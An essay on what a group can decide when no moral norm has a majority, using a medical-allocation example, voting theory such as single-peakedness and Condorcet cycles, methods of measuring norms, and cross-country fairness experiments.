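# When No Moral Norm Has a Majority: Combining Conflicting Values into One Decision

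## Norms, majorities and a worked case

People who have to act together often disagree about what morality requires. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of procedures for turning many people's votes, rankings or judgments into one decision. The most familiar procedure is majority rule, which selects the option that more than half of the people favour. With two options and no tie, majority rule always produces an answer. With three or more, it may not, because support can split so that no option has more than half. If the options are moral norms and support splits this way, there is no norm that most people think is right, even though each person has a definite view.

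### The allocation case

One hundred people must choose a rule for allocating a scarce medical treatment. Forty want to save the most years of life (L, for life-years), thirty-five want to treat the sickest patients first (N, for need), and twenty-five want to draw lots (E, for equal chances). L has the most supporters, but sixty people prefer a different rule, so there is no majority view for a hospital director to follow.

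All of these rules have uses. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, reviewed eight simple principles for allocating things like organs and vaccines, including L, N and E. The case for L is that if a year of life is valuable, more years are more valuable, and some disaster triage works this way. But L ignores who gets the years, so an extra one may go to somebody who has already had many. N fits the "rule of rescue", the conviction that we must save people in imminent danger of death, and emergency rooms use it. But a surgeon who follows N may give a liver to an acutely ill patient while someone with a slower liver disease goes without and later ends up worse off. Lotteries express the equal moral status of the patients, require little information about them and are hard to corrupt, but they give a patient who would gain forty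 years the same chance as one who would gain four months.

Persad and colleagues conclude that L and E are insufficient on their own, that N is flawed outright, and that a defensible system must combine several principles. Two critics, Kerstein and Bognar, disagreed about N and support treating the sickest first. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) replied to them in *Standing By Our Principles*.

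The 40/35/25 split is invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and real opinion looks different. Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016), in *How to fairly allocate scarce medical resources*, asked 1,267 people online how fair they found various allocation principles. For donor organs, 83.8% of lay respondents called sickest-first fair. General practitioners rated prognosis (close to L) highest, with 79.7% calling it fair, compared with 74.5% for sickest-first. Both groups considered lotteries very unfair, so a real group might include few supporters of E. Respondents could also call several principles fair, whereas in the allocation case each person has to pick one. The two figures for general practitioners add up to 154.2%, so at least 54% of them called both principles fair.

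### What counts as a norm

A norm here is a standard that rates every available action as required, allowed or wrong. Suppose a hospital has one dose left of a treatment that three patients need. Ana and Cleo are stable, and each would gain thirty years from it. Ben will die this week without it and would gain two years from it. The hospital can choose one patient directly or draw lots among all three.

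| Norm (supporters) | Treat Ana | Treat Ben | Treat Cleo | Draw lots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L (40) | allowed | wrong | allowed | wrong |
| N (35) | wrong | required | wrong | wrong |
| E (25) | wrong | wrong | wrong | required |

Each row of the table is a norm, and each column is one of the hospital's four options. For each option, a majority thinks it would be wrong. Sixty people think it wrong to treat Ana, and the same sixty think it wrong to treat Cleo. Sixty-five think it wrong to treat Ben, and seventy-five think it wrong to draw lots.

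The definition uses the whole row, not just the verdict on one action, because people can reach the same verdict from different standards. If Ben had been both the sickest patient and the one with the most years to gain, seventy-five people would have backed treating him, but they would have split again over the next dose. The definition follows Panizza, Dimant and colleagues (2023), who argue in *Measuring Norm Pluralism and Tolerance* that knowing a norm requires knowing how appropriate every action is, not just which one is most appropriate.

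Defining norms this way makes majorities rarer. In *Measuring norm pluralism and perceived polarization in US politics*, Panizza, Dimant and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to rate policies as appropriate, inappropriate or neither. There were only two marijuana policies to rate, legal medical use and legal recreational use, but even two policies allow nine combinations of ratings. The more actions there are, the less likely two people are to match on all of them. So a population can be further from a majority norm than a poll on any single policy would suggest.

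Norm pluralism means that several distinct norms for the same situation exist in one population. The hundred people have three such norms. Panizza and colleagues give the example of masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, when some people believed the norm was to wear one in public places and others believed it was to carry on as before.

Many researchers use "norm" in a more social sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), norms are a group's rules, which its members typically enforce through sanctions and social pressure. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) also requires a large enough fraction of the population to classify behaviour in mutually coherent ways. On that account, L, N and E might be moral opinions held by three factions, with no norm across the whole hundred. A reader who prefers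 the stricter usage can substitute "moral standard" for "norm" without changing the counting problem.

### Counting the hundred

A majority is more than half of those counted, here at least fifty-one people. A plurality is the largest share, whatever its size. L has a plurality, but nothing has a majority. Whether there is a majority depends on who is counted. If none of E's supporters voted, L would have forty votes out of seventy-five, a majority of 53%, even though it had gained no supporters.

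A profile is the full list of how each person ranks the options. The numbers 40, 35 and 25 cover only first choices, and voting rules differ in how they use second and third choices.

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a profile into one collective choice or ranking. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, require such a rule to return at least one option for every profile. "Adopt whichever norm the most people put first" is an aggregation rule, and with these hundred people it selects L. "Adopt whichever norm more than half put first" fails the requirement because it selects nothing here.

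The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the study of these rules to an eighteenth-century argument between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet over who ought to win an election. Both men examined procedures one at a time. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow instead listed conditions that a procedure might have to meet, and proved that no procedure meets them all when there are three or more options. His framework suits moral disagreement as well as elections because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, he took people's rankings to depend on their socially directed "values" and not only on their personal "tastes".

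### One's own view and one's guess about everyone else

Each of the hundred has a view about the right rule and a belief about what the other ninety-nine approve of, and the two can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) calls the first a personal normative belief and the second a normative expectation. Its example is a 1972 report in which all the landlords interviewed were willing to rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Similar errors occur on a national scale. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, respondents' errors in estimating this support averaged 25.5% in the states where Biden's 2020 election margin was largest and 28.1% in the states where Trump's was.

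If sixty of the hundred wrongly believed that most of the others favour N, a majority would answer N when asked what most people here approve of, but 35% would answer N when asked what they themselves think is right. A headline about "majority opinion" could come from a good survey using either question. The difference also matters for behaviour, because people's guesses about others, rather than their private views, often affect what they do. The figures 40, 35 and 25 count people's own views.

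### Three questions

Three questions about the hundred people are easy to confuse: what they believe is right, what is right, and what the group should do.

A survey can answer the first question, and the 40/35/25 split answers it completely for first choices. The second is a question for ethics. In the study by Krütli and colleagues, 83.8% of lay respondents disagree with Persad and colleagues about sickest-first, but we can't tell from that percentage who is mistaken. People criticise the prevailing norms of their own communities as unfair, which would be hard to understand if "prevailing" meant "right". Whether majority support is at least some evidence of rightness is a separate matter.

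The group has to decide what to do because somebody has to get the dose. A person can, without contradiction, believe one option is right and another is what the group should do. One of E's supporters might think that lots are the only fair method and also that the group, having held a proper vote, should go ahead with L. Governments often face this question. Switzerland's regulation on donor organs, as Krütli and colleagues describe it, gives first priority to patients whose lives are at immediate risk and second priority to those who would benefit most, with waiting time among the criteria that break ties. That is roughly N first and L second. The officials who wrote it consulted more than seventy stakeholders, including three institutions of academic ethics, but did not have to wait for the ethicists to agree.

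Arguments for majority rule differ in which of these questions they address. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes a procedural argument from an epistemic one. The procedural argument rests on Kenneth May's 1952 theorem. For a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that can handle every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to changed votes in the right direction (so that one changed vote breaks a tie). These properties are reasons for a group to decide by majority whatever the truth about the options. The epistemic argument treats votes as evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on the vote, so it is an attempt to infer what is right from what people believe.

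Neither argument makes the group's decision morally neutral. Baum and Slavkovik stress that someone must decide who has standing, how to measure people's views and which procedure to apply, and that these are moral choices. The allocation case includes several such choices. It leaves open whether the hundred are patients, doctors or taxpayers, and general practitioners and lay people in the survey ranked different principles first. It also counts only first choices, though it could have counted every principle a person finds acceptable.

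### The puzzle

With the terms in place, the difficulty fits into a short argument.

1. The group should follow the norm that a majority of its members accept.
2. No norm has a majority.
3. So the instruction in (1) gives the group no result.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that the group cannot decide by following one particular instruction. It does not show that no allocation is right, or that the group may do as it likes. Much of the first premise's appeal probably comes from choices between two options, where May's theorem supports it and only an exact tie leaves the group without an answer.

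Most solutions reject premise 1. The group could let a plurality decide, and L would win with forty supporters. It could collect full rankings and apply another aggregation rule. It could draw lots between the three norms, which differs from adopting E because the draw might well pick L. Or, like Persad and colleagues, it could choose several principles on their merits and combine them into a rule, without asking what most people accept. Anyone who holds that the group should simply do what is right also rejects premise 1, and must then explain how a hundred people who disagree about what is right can follow that advice.

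Premise 2 is harder to reject, because the case stipulates the numbers. Redescribing the options can produce a large majority, but not for a norm in the sense defined above. The seventy-five supporters of L and N agree that facts about the patients, not chance, should decide who gets the treatment. That view does not rate all the available actions, because it leaves open whether to treat Ana or Ben. The group could also talk until enough people change their minds, or consider a fourth rule. A mixed rule might win a majority, since 72.6% of the general practitioners whom Krütli and colleagues surveyed called a sequence of youngest-first, prognosis and lottery fair for donor organs. But slightly more of the same doctors called sickest-first fair.

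One can also accept both premises and the conclusion. Perhaps a group without a majority norm should have no common rule, and each member should follow their own norm. That can work where people can act separately, but with one dose and three patients, it leaves the decision to whoever happens to have the dose.

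## Disagreement between norms and disagreement of degree

Suppose all one hundred people accept L and want to save the most years of life. They may still disagree about how to apply it. Some treatments add very little time, so the group has to decide how large a gain must be to count. Twenty people say one year, twenty-five say three, thirty say five and twenty-five say ten. No threshold has a majority, and the most popular one, five years, has fewer supporters than L had in the original case.

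Majority voting can still give this group an answer if each person likes a threshold less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. Someone who wants ten years, for example, would prefer five to three and three to one. Five years then wins every two-way vote.

| Vote | For five years | For the other threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Five against one | at least 55 | at most 45 |
| Five against three | 55 | 45 |
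| Five against ten | 75 | 25 |

The first row gives limits because people whose favourite is three years could prefer either one year or five, which lie on opposite sides of three. Social choice theorists call a profile single-peaked if the options fit on one line in this way. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other in a two-way majority vote.

The hundred people here have a disagreement of degree, which means they accept the same norm but disagree about how strictly or how far to apply it. The boundary with norm pluralism is not perfectly sharp. All four thresholds lead to the same verdicts on Ana, Ben and Cleo. But if one patient would gain four years and another two, a person with a one-year threshold thinks the hospital must treat the first, while a person with a five-year threshold thinks it may treat either. It makes more sense to count these as versions of one norm,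 even though the definition of a norm, read literally, would make them two. They differ only in a single number, and everyone agrees on what that number measures.

### Why the median wins

The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the success of five years is no accident. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the result, if a profile is single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority cycles cannot occur and the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. (A majority cycle is a pattern in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.)

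When people are lined up by their favourite option, the median option, M, is the favourite of the person in the middle. M beats every other option in a majority vote. Against any option to its left, the middle person votes for M. So does everyone whose favourite lies further right, because M lies between that option and their favourite. With n voters, that makes at least (n + 1)/2 votes, which is more than half. Options to the right of M lose for the same reason.

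Because one hundred is an even number, two people are in the middle, the fiftieth and the fifty-first. Both favour five years, so the proof holds. If twenty-five people had favoured each threshold, the fiftieth would have wanted three years and the fifty-first five, and the vote between those two would have been tied. A chair can break such a tie, which is the worst that can happen for first place, as *Duncan Black* (Vlek, 2009) explains.

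Vlek also points out that only the order of the options matters, not how strongly anyone feels, and that no group of voters can get a result they like better by misreporting their views. Averaging lacks this protection. If the twenty-five people who want ten years all claimed to want forty, the group's average threshold would rise from 4.95 years to 12.45, but the median would stay at five.

The outcome depends on the assumption about lower choices, which can fail even when the options are numbers. Black expected it to hold for numerical questions such as the school-leaving age. But somebody might think that L should count either every year or only life-changing gains, and that anything in between is arbitrary. That person could rank the thresholds ten, one, three, five. If all twenty-five supporters of ten years ranked them this way, five years would lose to three by 70 votes to 30, even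 though nobody's first choice had changed.

A group without a majority can still have an answer if its members share an ordering of the options, even if they agree on little else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three bears choose a temperature for their porridge. Papa wants it hot, Mama wants it cold and Baby wants it warm, with hot as Baby's second choice. Each has a different favourite, but they all treat temperature as the issue, and warm porridge wins.

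### Norms without a ready-made line

Unlike numbers of years, L, N and E have no natural order, so any shared ordering has to come from how people rank them. With three options, the profile is single-peaked if at least one option is nobody's last choice, because that option can go in the middle of the line.

In the original split, L has forty supporters, N has thirty-five and E has twenty-five. L's supporters might rank the norms L, N, E, and E's supporters might rank them E, L, N. N's supporters might dislike lotteries most, because they think facts about the patients should decide, and rank the norms N, L, E. With these rankings, nobody puts L last, so the norms fit on a line with L between N and E. L beats N by 65 to 35 and E by 75 to 25.

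But N's supporters might instead dislike L most, because a lottery gives a dying patient a chance and L may give that patient none. Their ranking is then N, E, L, and every norm is some group's last choice. L still beats N by 65 to 35, and N beats E by 75 to 25, but E now beats L by 60 to 40. Changing only how these 35 people order their second and third choices thus produces a majority cycle, in which no norm is a Condorcet winner.

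Both orderings are reasonable for someone who believes in treating the sickest first. We therefore cannot tell from the group's three distinct norms alone whether majority voting has an answer. Having three norms removes the guarantee that came with a single scale, but an ordering may still exist, and discussion may help to create one.

Weaker patterns than single-peakedness also rule out cycles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen showed that it is enough for every set of three options to contain one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. If people either love lotteries or hate them, nobody will put E second, so the hundred cannot have a cycle. One ranking that breaks the pattern need not create a cycle either. In simulations by Niemi, which *Partial Single-Peakedness* explains and extends, a group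 was more likely to have a consistent majority ranking when a larger share of its members had rankings that fitted one line.

### What averages leave out

All of this requires knowing how each person rates or ranks the whole set of options, but surveys often report the share of people who approve of each action separately. Here are two imaginary towns and two actions, A and B.

| | Approve only A | Approve only B | Approve both | Approve neither |
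|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easton | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Weston | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

In each town 50 per cent approve of A and 50 per cent approve of B, so those figures alone don't show how different the towns' moral situations are. In Easton two norms conflict directly, so switching from A to B would satisfy everyone who was objecting and upset everyone who wasn't. In Weston the same half of the population objects to both actions, so switching would change nothing for anybody. A council in Weston might do well to look for a third action.

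These are the two ends of a range. Let t be the percentage of people who approve of both actions. If 50 per cent approve of each action, then 50 − t per cent approve of only the first, 50 − t per cent approve of only the second, and t per cent approve of neither. Any t from 0 to 50 fits the published figures.

With more actions the gap grows quickly. Panizza and colleagues asked people to rate five ways of dividing a sum of money as appropriate, inappropriate or neither, which allows 3⁵ = 243 different norms. Reporting the ratings of each action separately takes ten independent percentages, while reporting the share of people who hold each norm takes 242. Asking for the full distribution of opinion on each action, rather than just an average, doesn't solve the problem. Panizza and colleagues give the example of blowing one's nose in public. One can learn what share of people approve of it,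 and what share approve of sniffing, without learning how many approve of sniffing and disapprove of nose-blowing.

Rankings have the same difficulty. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) proves that the results of all two-way comparisons do not determine how much an option's rank varies from person to person. Single-peaked profiles are an exception. Their structure, which also gives a majority vote its winner, makes two-way comparisons enough to capture the disagreement. According to the paper, such cases are rare.

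### Two ways of asking about norms

One way to find out which norms people hold is to ask each person to rate every action and keep each person's answers together. But nobody can check whether the answers are honest, and people may prefer to give respectable ones. Economists have therefore looked for questions where they can pay for accuracy, and have mostly asked people about each other.

Krupka and Weber introduced the most widely used method in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013). Participants read about a choice someone faces and all the available actions. They rate each action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The scale has no neutral point, because participants trying to match each other might all choose it for reasons unrelated to any norm. At the end, the experimenter picks one action at random and pays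 a bonus ($5 or $10, depending on the site) to everyone who gave it the most common rating in the session. The bonus gives participants a reason to report the rating they expect most others to give, rather than their own opinion. Researchers hope that a shared norm will be the most obvious thing for participants to match on.

Krupka and Weber convert the four ratings to −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and take the average for each action. The list of averages is the norm, and two lists can differ even when people agree on which action is best. Participants rated an equal split of $10 as the most appropriate outcome whether one person started with all the money and could give some away or both started with $5 and one could take from the other. But they rated ending up with $8 lower when it involved taking (an average of −0.67) than when it involved giving too little (−0.44).

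The Easton and Weston problem also begins to appear in the averages from the same experiment. For someone who starts with $10, giving away $4 scored 0.14 and giving away all $10 scored 0.18. Both scores look like lukewarm approval, but 61% of participants rated giving $4 "somewhat" appropriate, while 43% rated giving $10 "very" appropriate and 26% rated it "very" inappropriate. Participants were guessing at each other's answers, so the split over giving $10 might reflect uncertainty about the norm as well as a real division of opinion.

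A more basic problem is that the payment rule can produce a "norm" that nobody holds. Suppose participants know the 40/35/25 split between L, N and E, and each reports the most common verdict on each of the hospital's four options. A majority rejects each option, so the measured norm would condemn all four. The method works better when researchers know in advance which groups to separate. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) used it to study tipping and punctuality with participants born inside and outside the United States, and varied whom the participants had to match.

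Panizza and colleagues designed the Norm-Drawing Task for cases where nobody knows the groups beforehand. It has two steps.

1. Participants draw the norms they think exist in the population. A screen shows all the actions, and the participant marks each as appropriate, inappropriate or neither. A complete set of marks is one norm. The participant can then add another drawing, up to a maximum of ten.
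2. Participants divide 100 imaginary people among their drawings, to show how common they think each norm is.

The researchers then compare the number of people each participant assigned to each norm with the average across participants. They take the smaller of the two numbers for each norm and add these up to get the overlap, Σ min(pᵢ, p̄ᵢ), where pᵢ is the participant's number for norm i and p̄ᵢ is the average. An overlap of 75 gives the participant a 75% chance of winning a prize.

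Suppose that the average answer is 40 people for L, 35 for N and 25 for E.

| Participant's answer | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| L 100 | 40% |
| L 60, N 40 | 40 + 35 = 75% |
| L 40, N 35, E 15, and 10 for a norm nobody else drew | 40 + 35 + 15 + 0 = 90% |
| L 40, N 35, E 25 | 100% |

Participants earn less if they invent a norm or leave out one that others draw. Under Krupka and Weber's rule, someone who knows that a minority holds a different norm gains nothing by mentioning it, whereas here that knowledge raises their chance of winning a prize.

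Panizza and colleagues later tested the task on American politics, where the main groups are known. They asked some respondents to draw the norms of "Americans", without mentioning parties, and compared the drawings with Democratic and Republican norms they had measured separately using Krupka and Weber's method. Respondents could generally identify both parties' norms. This is good evidence that the task can find groups nobody has named, though parties are about the easiest to find.

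The method records what people believe about others' views, so a widely shared mistake will show up as a norm. The incentive to report rare norms is also weak. In the political study the prize was $1, so leaving out a norm with an average of two people cost a respondent two cents. Two drawings that differ in a single rating count as different norms, so a researcher still has to judge which differences are disagreements of degree and which are disagreements between norms. Among the views that party members drew of their own side, some differed only slightly while others looked like real division.

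### Are norms only weights?

On one view, every conflict of norms is really a disagreement of degree, so there is no need to judge which kind a conflict is. All hundred people care about years of life, urgent need and equal chances, but L's supporters give more weight to years, N's to need and E's to chances. The three apparent norms are, on this view, different weightings of the same three values.

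There are good reasons to hold this view. Few people think that the other side's values are worth nothing, and most general practitioners in a survey by Krütli and colleagues called both sickest-first and prognosis fair. The view is also a standard assumption in some research on learning people's values. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes work in which each person chooses by combining several values, and the researcher tries to recover the relative importance of those values.

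If there are only two values, the objection succeeds completely. Suppose each person gives years a weight w between 0 and 1, and need a weight of 1 − w. An option's score is w times its rating for years plus (1 − w) times its rating for need. The gap between any two options' scores changes linearly with w, so it crosses zero at most once. Everyone with a w on one side of the crossing prefers one option, and everyone on the other side prefers the other. If the number of people is odd, the person with the median w is therefore on the winning side of every two-way vote, so the majority ranks the options exactly as that person does. That ranking comes from one person's scores, so it can't contain a cycle. Profiles of this sort are called single-crossing, and *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) surveys them alongside single-peaked ones.

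The argument fails when there is a third value. Suppose for simplicity that each norm fully serves its own value and does nothing for the other two, so that a norm's score is the weight on its value.

| People | Weight on years | Weight on need | Weight on equal chances | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | L, N, E |
| 35 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | N, E, L |
| 25 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | E, L, N |

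Everyone accepts all three values, but the majority cycle from before still results. Because the three weights add up to one, two of them can vary independently, so people are spread over a triangle and there may be no middle person. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, make the general point that Black's conclusion does not extend to options that differ in more than one dimension. The objection could therefore be entirely right about moral psychology and still not restore the guarantee that made disagreement of degree manageable.

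The view that moral convictions are weights is probably not entirely right about moral psychology. Some people hold that certain acts are wrong whatever the benefit. For example, someone might think that a hospital must never take a dose away from a patient who has already started treatment. If that conviction were a weight, it would have an exchange rate. If the rate were five hundred years of life, the hospital could take the dose to save five hundred and one, but this person thinks the hospital may not take it however many years that would save.

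A defender of weights can answer that real hospitals never face such numbers. If one dose can gain at most eighty years, a weight of eighty-one gives the same verdicts as an absolute ban in every such case. This is correct, so people's ordinary choices may not reveal which kind of view they hold. The two views can differ when breaking the rule once would prevent others from breaking it twice. If the weight attaches to the number of doses taken away, taking one is better than letting others take two, however heavy the weight. Somebody who believes in the ban may still refuse to take the one. The defender could count only the doses that the hospital itself takes, but then two hospitals would be minimising different things, and it would be harder to say that they share a value and differ over its weight.

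There is some evidence that people's norms differ in form as well as in emphasis. Kimbrough, Krupka and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of norms and norm-following propensity*, found that adolescents' ratings of ways to share money fell into distinct classes. The researchers interpret some as consequentialist, concerned with results, and others as deontological, concerned with keeping to a rule. These interpretations rest on the shape of ratings made in a game with small stakes, so they don't show that any of the adolescents would keep to their norm however high the stakes.

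The most radical reply starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that some fundamental values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, uses this argument against attempts to write human values into AI systems as a weighted sum. On this reading of Berlin, there are no correct weights to find. A designer can put off choosing weights by keeping every option that no other option beats on all values at once. But when the system acts, it has to pick one of them, and Spizzirri argues that it must then weight the values implicitly, choose arbitrarily or hand the decision to a person. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* criticizes weighted sums more mildly, for resolving every trade-off automatically and so hiding conflicts that people experience.

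One objection to Berlin's claim is that people make these choices all the time, and if a person's choices are consistent enough, weights can describe them even if the person never thought in those terms. Berlin's defenders can reply that a choice alone does not show that one claim outweighed the other. A doctor who can treat only one of two patients has to pick one, even if neither patient's claim is stronger.

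Berlin's claim that values have no common measure is harder to defend in extreme cases. Almost everyone would accept a very slightly unfair procedure to give a patient thirty more years of life. If fairness and years of life had no common measure at all, it is hard to see how that comparison could be so easy. The claim seems safer if it covers only the difficult cases between the extremes.

Values that lack a common measure can also still produce a ranking. Someone who always treats the sickest patient, and looks at years only to break ties, can rank any set of patients without saying how many years an emergency is worth. Spizzirri therefore needs a further argument to get from Berlin's claim to the conclusion that no complete ordering of outcomes exists.

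Defenders of the view that some moral claims can't be ranked sometimes cite hesitation as evidence. Suppose a doctor can't decide between Ben, who will die this week, and Ana, who would gain thirty years. If the two claims were exactly equal, an extra month for Ana would settle the choice. It usually wouldn't, so apparently the claims aren't equal and neither outranks the other. But a doctor who believed the claims could be weighed, and was unsure of the weights, would hesitate in the same way, and the extra month wouldn't settle that doctor's choice either.

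Berlin's thesis is about values themselves, whereas the weights objection is about how people weigh them. A whole population could trade years against need at a fixed rate and be wrong to do so. To find out whether people do trade them this way, one could ask N's supporters how many years Ana would have to gain before they would treat her instead of Ben. Those who name a figure are treating need as a weight. Those who say no figure would be enough either have an absolute rule or give need so much weight that no lifespan could exceed it. Those who say they can't answer may agree with Berlin or may just be unsure what they think.

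## How many norms real populations hold

The best counts of norms in real populations come from experiments about pay. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, and was published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in September 2026. More than 65,000 people in 60 countries each decided how to split $6 between two strangers who had done the same online job. One worker had received all the money, and the respondent, called a spectator, could leave it there or move some of it to the other. The workers were real, and the decision set their pay. Spectators had no money of their own at stake, so they had no selfish reason to prefer one split to another.

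The researchers assigned each spectator at random to one of three versions, or treatments.

- In the luck treatment, a lottery had decided who got the $6.
- In the merit treatment, the more productive worker had got it.
- In the efficiency treatment, a lottery had decided, and half of any money the spectator moved would be lost.

Spectators had only three options, which 2020 slides by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, with the same title as the paper, list for the first two treatments as $6 and $0, $4.50 and $1.50, or $3 each. The researchers measure the inequality of each choice by its Gini coefficient, which here is the difference between the two workers' pay divided by their total pay, so the options score 1, 0.5 and 0. Spectators' choices averaged 0.366 when luck had caused the gap and 0.678 when performance had. Making redistribution costly raised the average for luck only to 0.417, so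 spectators cared much more about the source of the inequality than about the cost of reducing it.

### From choices to norms

The researchers distinguish three views of fairness. Each view covers both kinds of gap, so it is closer to what this report calls a norm than an opinion about only one kind would be.

| View | Gap caused by luck | Gap caused by performance |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | unfair | unfair |
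| Meritocratic | unfair | fair |
| Libertarian | fair | fair |

No spectator saw both the luck and the merit treatment, so the researchers never observed anyone's whole view and instead inferred the share of people holding each view by comparing groups. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) classifies people who split the money equally even in the merit treatment as egalitarians, and people who accept a gap in the luck treatment as libertarians. It calculates the share of meritocrats by subtracting the share who accept a gap under luck from the share who accept one under merit.

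Suppose 73 of every 100 people accept a gap under merit and 37 of every 100 accept one under luck. Then 27 are egalitarians, 37 are libertarians and 73 − 37 = 36 are meritocrats. Rutar (2026), in *The world's inequality paradox*, gives the paper's actual worldwide shares as 37% meritocrats, 37% libertarians and 27% egalitarians, which add to 101% because of rounding. No view has a majority, and the top two are tied.

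The subtraction assumes that nobody holds a fourth view, on which gaps from luck are fair and gaps from performance are unfair. This view is odd but not absurd, since someone might think that a lottery treats both workers equally while a productivity contest rewards whoever was born quicker. If five people in every hundred held it, the same choices would imply 22 egalitarians, 32 libertarians and 41 meritocrats. The estimate for meritocrats is therefore a minimum, and the other two are maximums. Meritocrats would have a worldwide majority only if about fifteen people in every hundred held the fourth view, which seems too many to be plausible.

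The population shares in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* can't be right, because they conflict with the average Gini in the same article. It puts libertarians at just under 20%, egalitarians at around 30% and meritocrats at about 50%, on the edge of a majority. If only the libertarians accept any gap caused by luck, the average Gini in the luck treatment must be below 0.20, even if every one of them left the winner with all $6. The article gives that average as 0.366.

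Rutar's 37% barely passes the same test. It implies that at most about 2% of people chose the middle split under luck. That seems low, so perhaps the shares and the averages weight countries differently.

### Countries with a majority norm

Some countries do have a majority norm, though it isn't the same one everywhere. Rutar lists the highest national shares.

| Population | Largest group | Share |
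|---|---|---|
| Canada | meritocrats | 70% |
| Australia | meritocrats | 68% |
| Italy | meritocrats | 65% |
| China | libertarians | 71% |
| Vietnam | libertarians | 64% |
| Uganda | libertarians | 63% |
| All 60 countries | meritocrats and libertarians | 37% each |

India probably has a libertarian majority too. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the study, reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. (Il Sole 24 Ore puts the share who accept such gains in China at 35 to 40%, another figure to distrust.)

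The meritocratic majorities are more certain than the libertarian ones, because the estimates are minimums for the share of meritocrats and maximums for the share of libertarians. Sampling error is unlikely to overturn any of the six majorities. Most countries had a little over 1,000 respondents, and if the researchers divided them evenly among the three treatments, the margin of error on a country's share of meritocrats is at most about eight percentage points. Italy's estimate is far enough from 50% to withstand an error of that size, but an estimate of 47% or 53% is too close to show whether meritocrats are a majority.

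In an earlier study, *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2016) ran the three treatments with representative samples of 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians and found no majority norm in either country. Meritocrats were the largest group in both, with 37.5% in the United States and 42.5% in Norway. The main difference was that the United States had more libertarians and Norway had more egalitarians. Tungodden later told Science Norway (*Which inequalities do people think are okay?*) that Norway is a meritocratic country and not an egalitarian one. This is a fair description of the largest group, but 57.5% of Norwegians in the 2016 study were not meritocrats.

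Norms also varied within each country. In both countries, conservatives accepted more inequality than other people, although this difference was smaller than the one between the countries. Highly educated Americans were more meritocratic than less educated ones, while in Norway social background made no clear difference. A norm could therefore have a majority among a country's graduates, who probably write most of its policies, without having one among the whole population.

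### Majorities on each question

Worldwide, about 63% of people reject a gap caused by luck, and about 73% accept a gap caused by performance. The meritocratic view combines these verdicts, but only 37% of people hold it. Both majorities are larger because egalitarians also reject the gap caused by luck and libertarians also accept the one caused by performance. A pollster who asked the two questions separately and reported the results accurately could easily lead readers to think that most people are meritocrats.

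The same pattern appears in the two-country study. *The Tolerance of American Inequality* (Chicago Policy Review, 2020) reports that most Americans equalised pay completely when luck had caused the gap, and most Norwegians accepted a gap that came from productivity. The countries' reputations might have suggested the reverse. Neither result establishes a majority norm in either country.

Any question with two possible answers will produce a majority unless there is a tie or people decline to answer. The experiments did not ask anyone for a second choice, but if egalitarians had to choose between meritocracy and libertarianism, they would presumably pick meritocracy, which would win by about 63 to 37. Libertarians would presumably prefer meritocracy to egalitarianism, and it would win that vote by about 73 to 27. If these guesses are right, the three views fit on a line with meritocracy in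 the middle, and meritocracy is a Condorcet winner even though it is the first choice of barely more than a third of the world.

Writers sometimes call a plurality a majority even when the wording of the question doesn't make it look like one. In *What do people value in equality?*, Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues (2025) report a similar division, with 38.7% "opportunity meritocrats", who want to redistribute people's initial chances, 35.2% libertarians and 25.6% egalitarians. Their summary says that "most respondents" are opportunity meritocrats, although more than 60% are not.

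In surveys about scarce medical care, respondents often call several principles fair when the survey allows it, so more than one principle can get a majority. In the Swiss survey by Krütli and colleagues, 83.8% of lay respondents said it was fair to treat the sickest first, but we can infer little from this about how many would choose that principle over the others. If people choose only principles they consider fair, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 83.8%.

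### People who fit none of the three views

Researchers can observe a person's whole view if they show that person more than one situation. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, did this with 271 MBA students at Cornell University, who each decided in all three treatments and could move money in steps of 50 cents. The researchers classified 9.9% as egalitarians, 22.7% as meritocrats and 23.2% as libertarians. The other 44.3% fitted none of these views.

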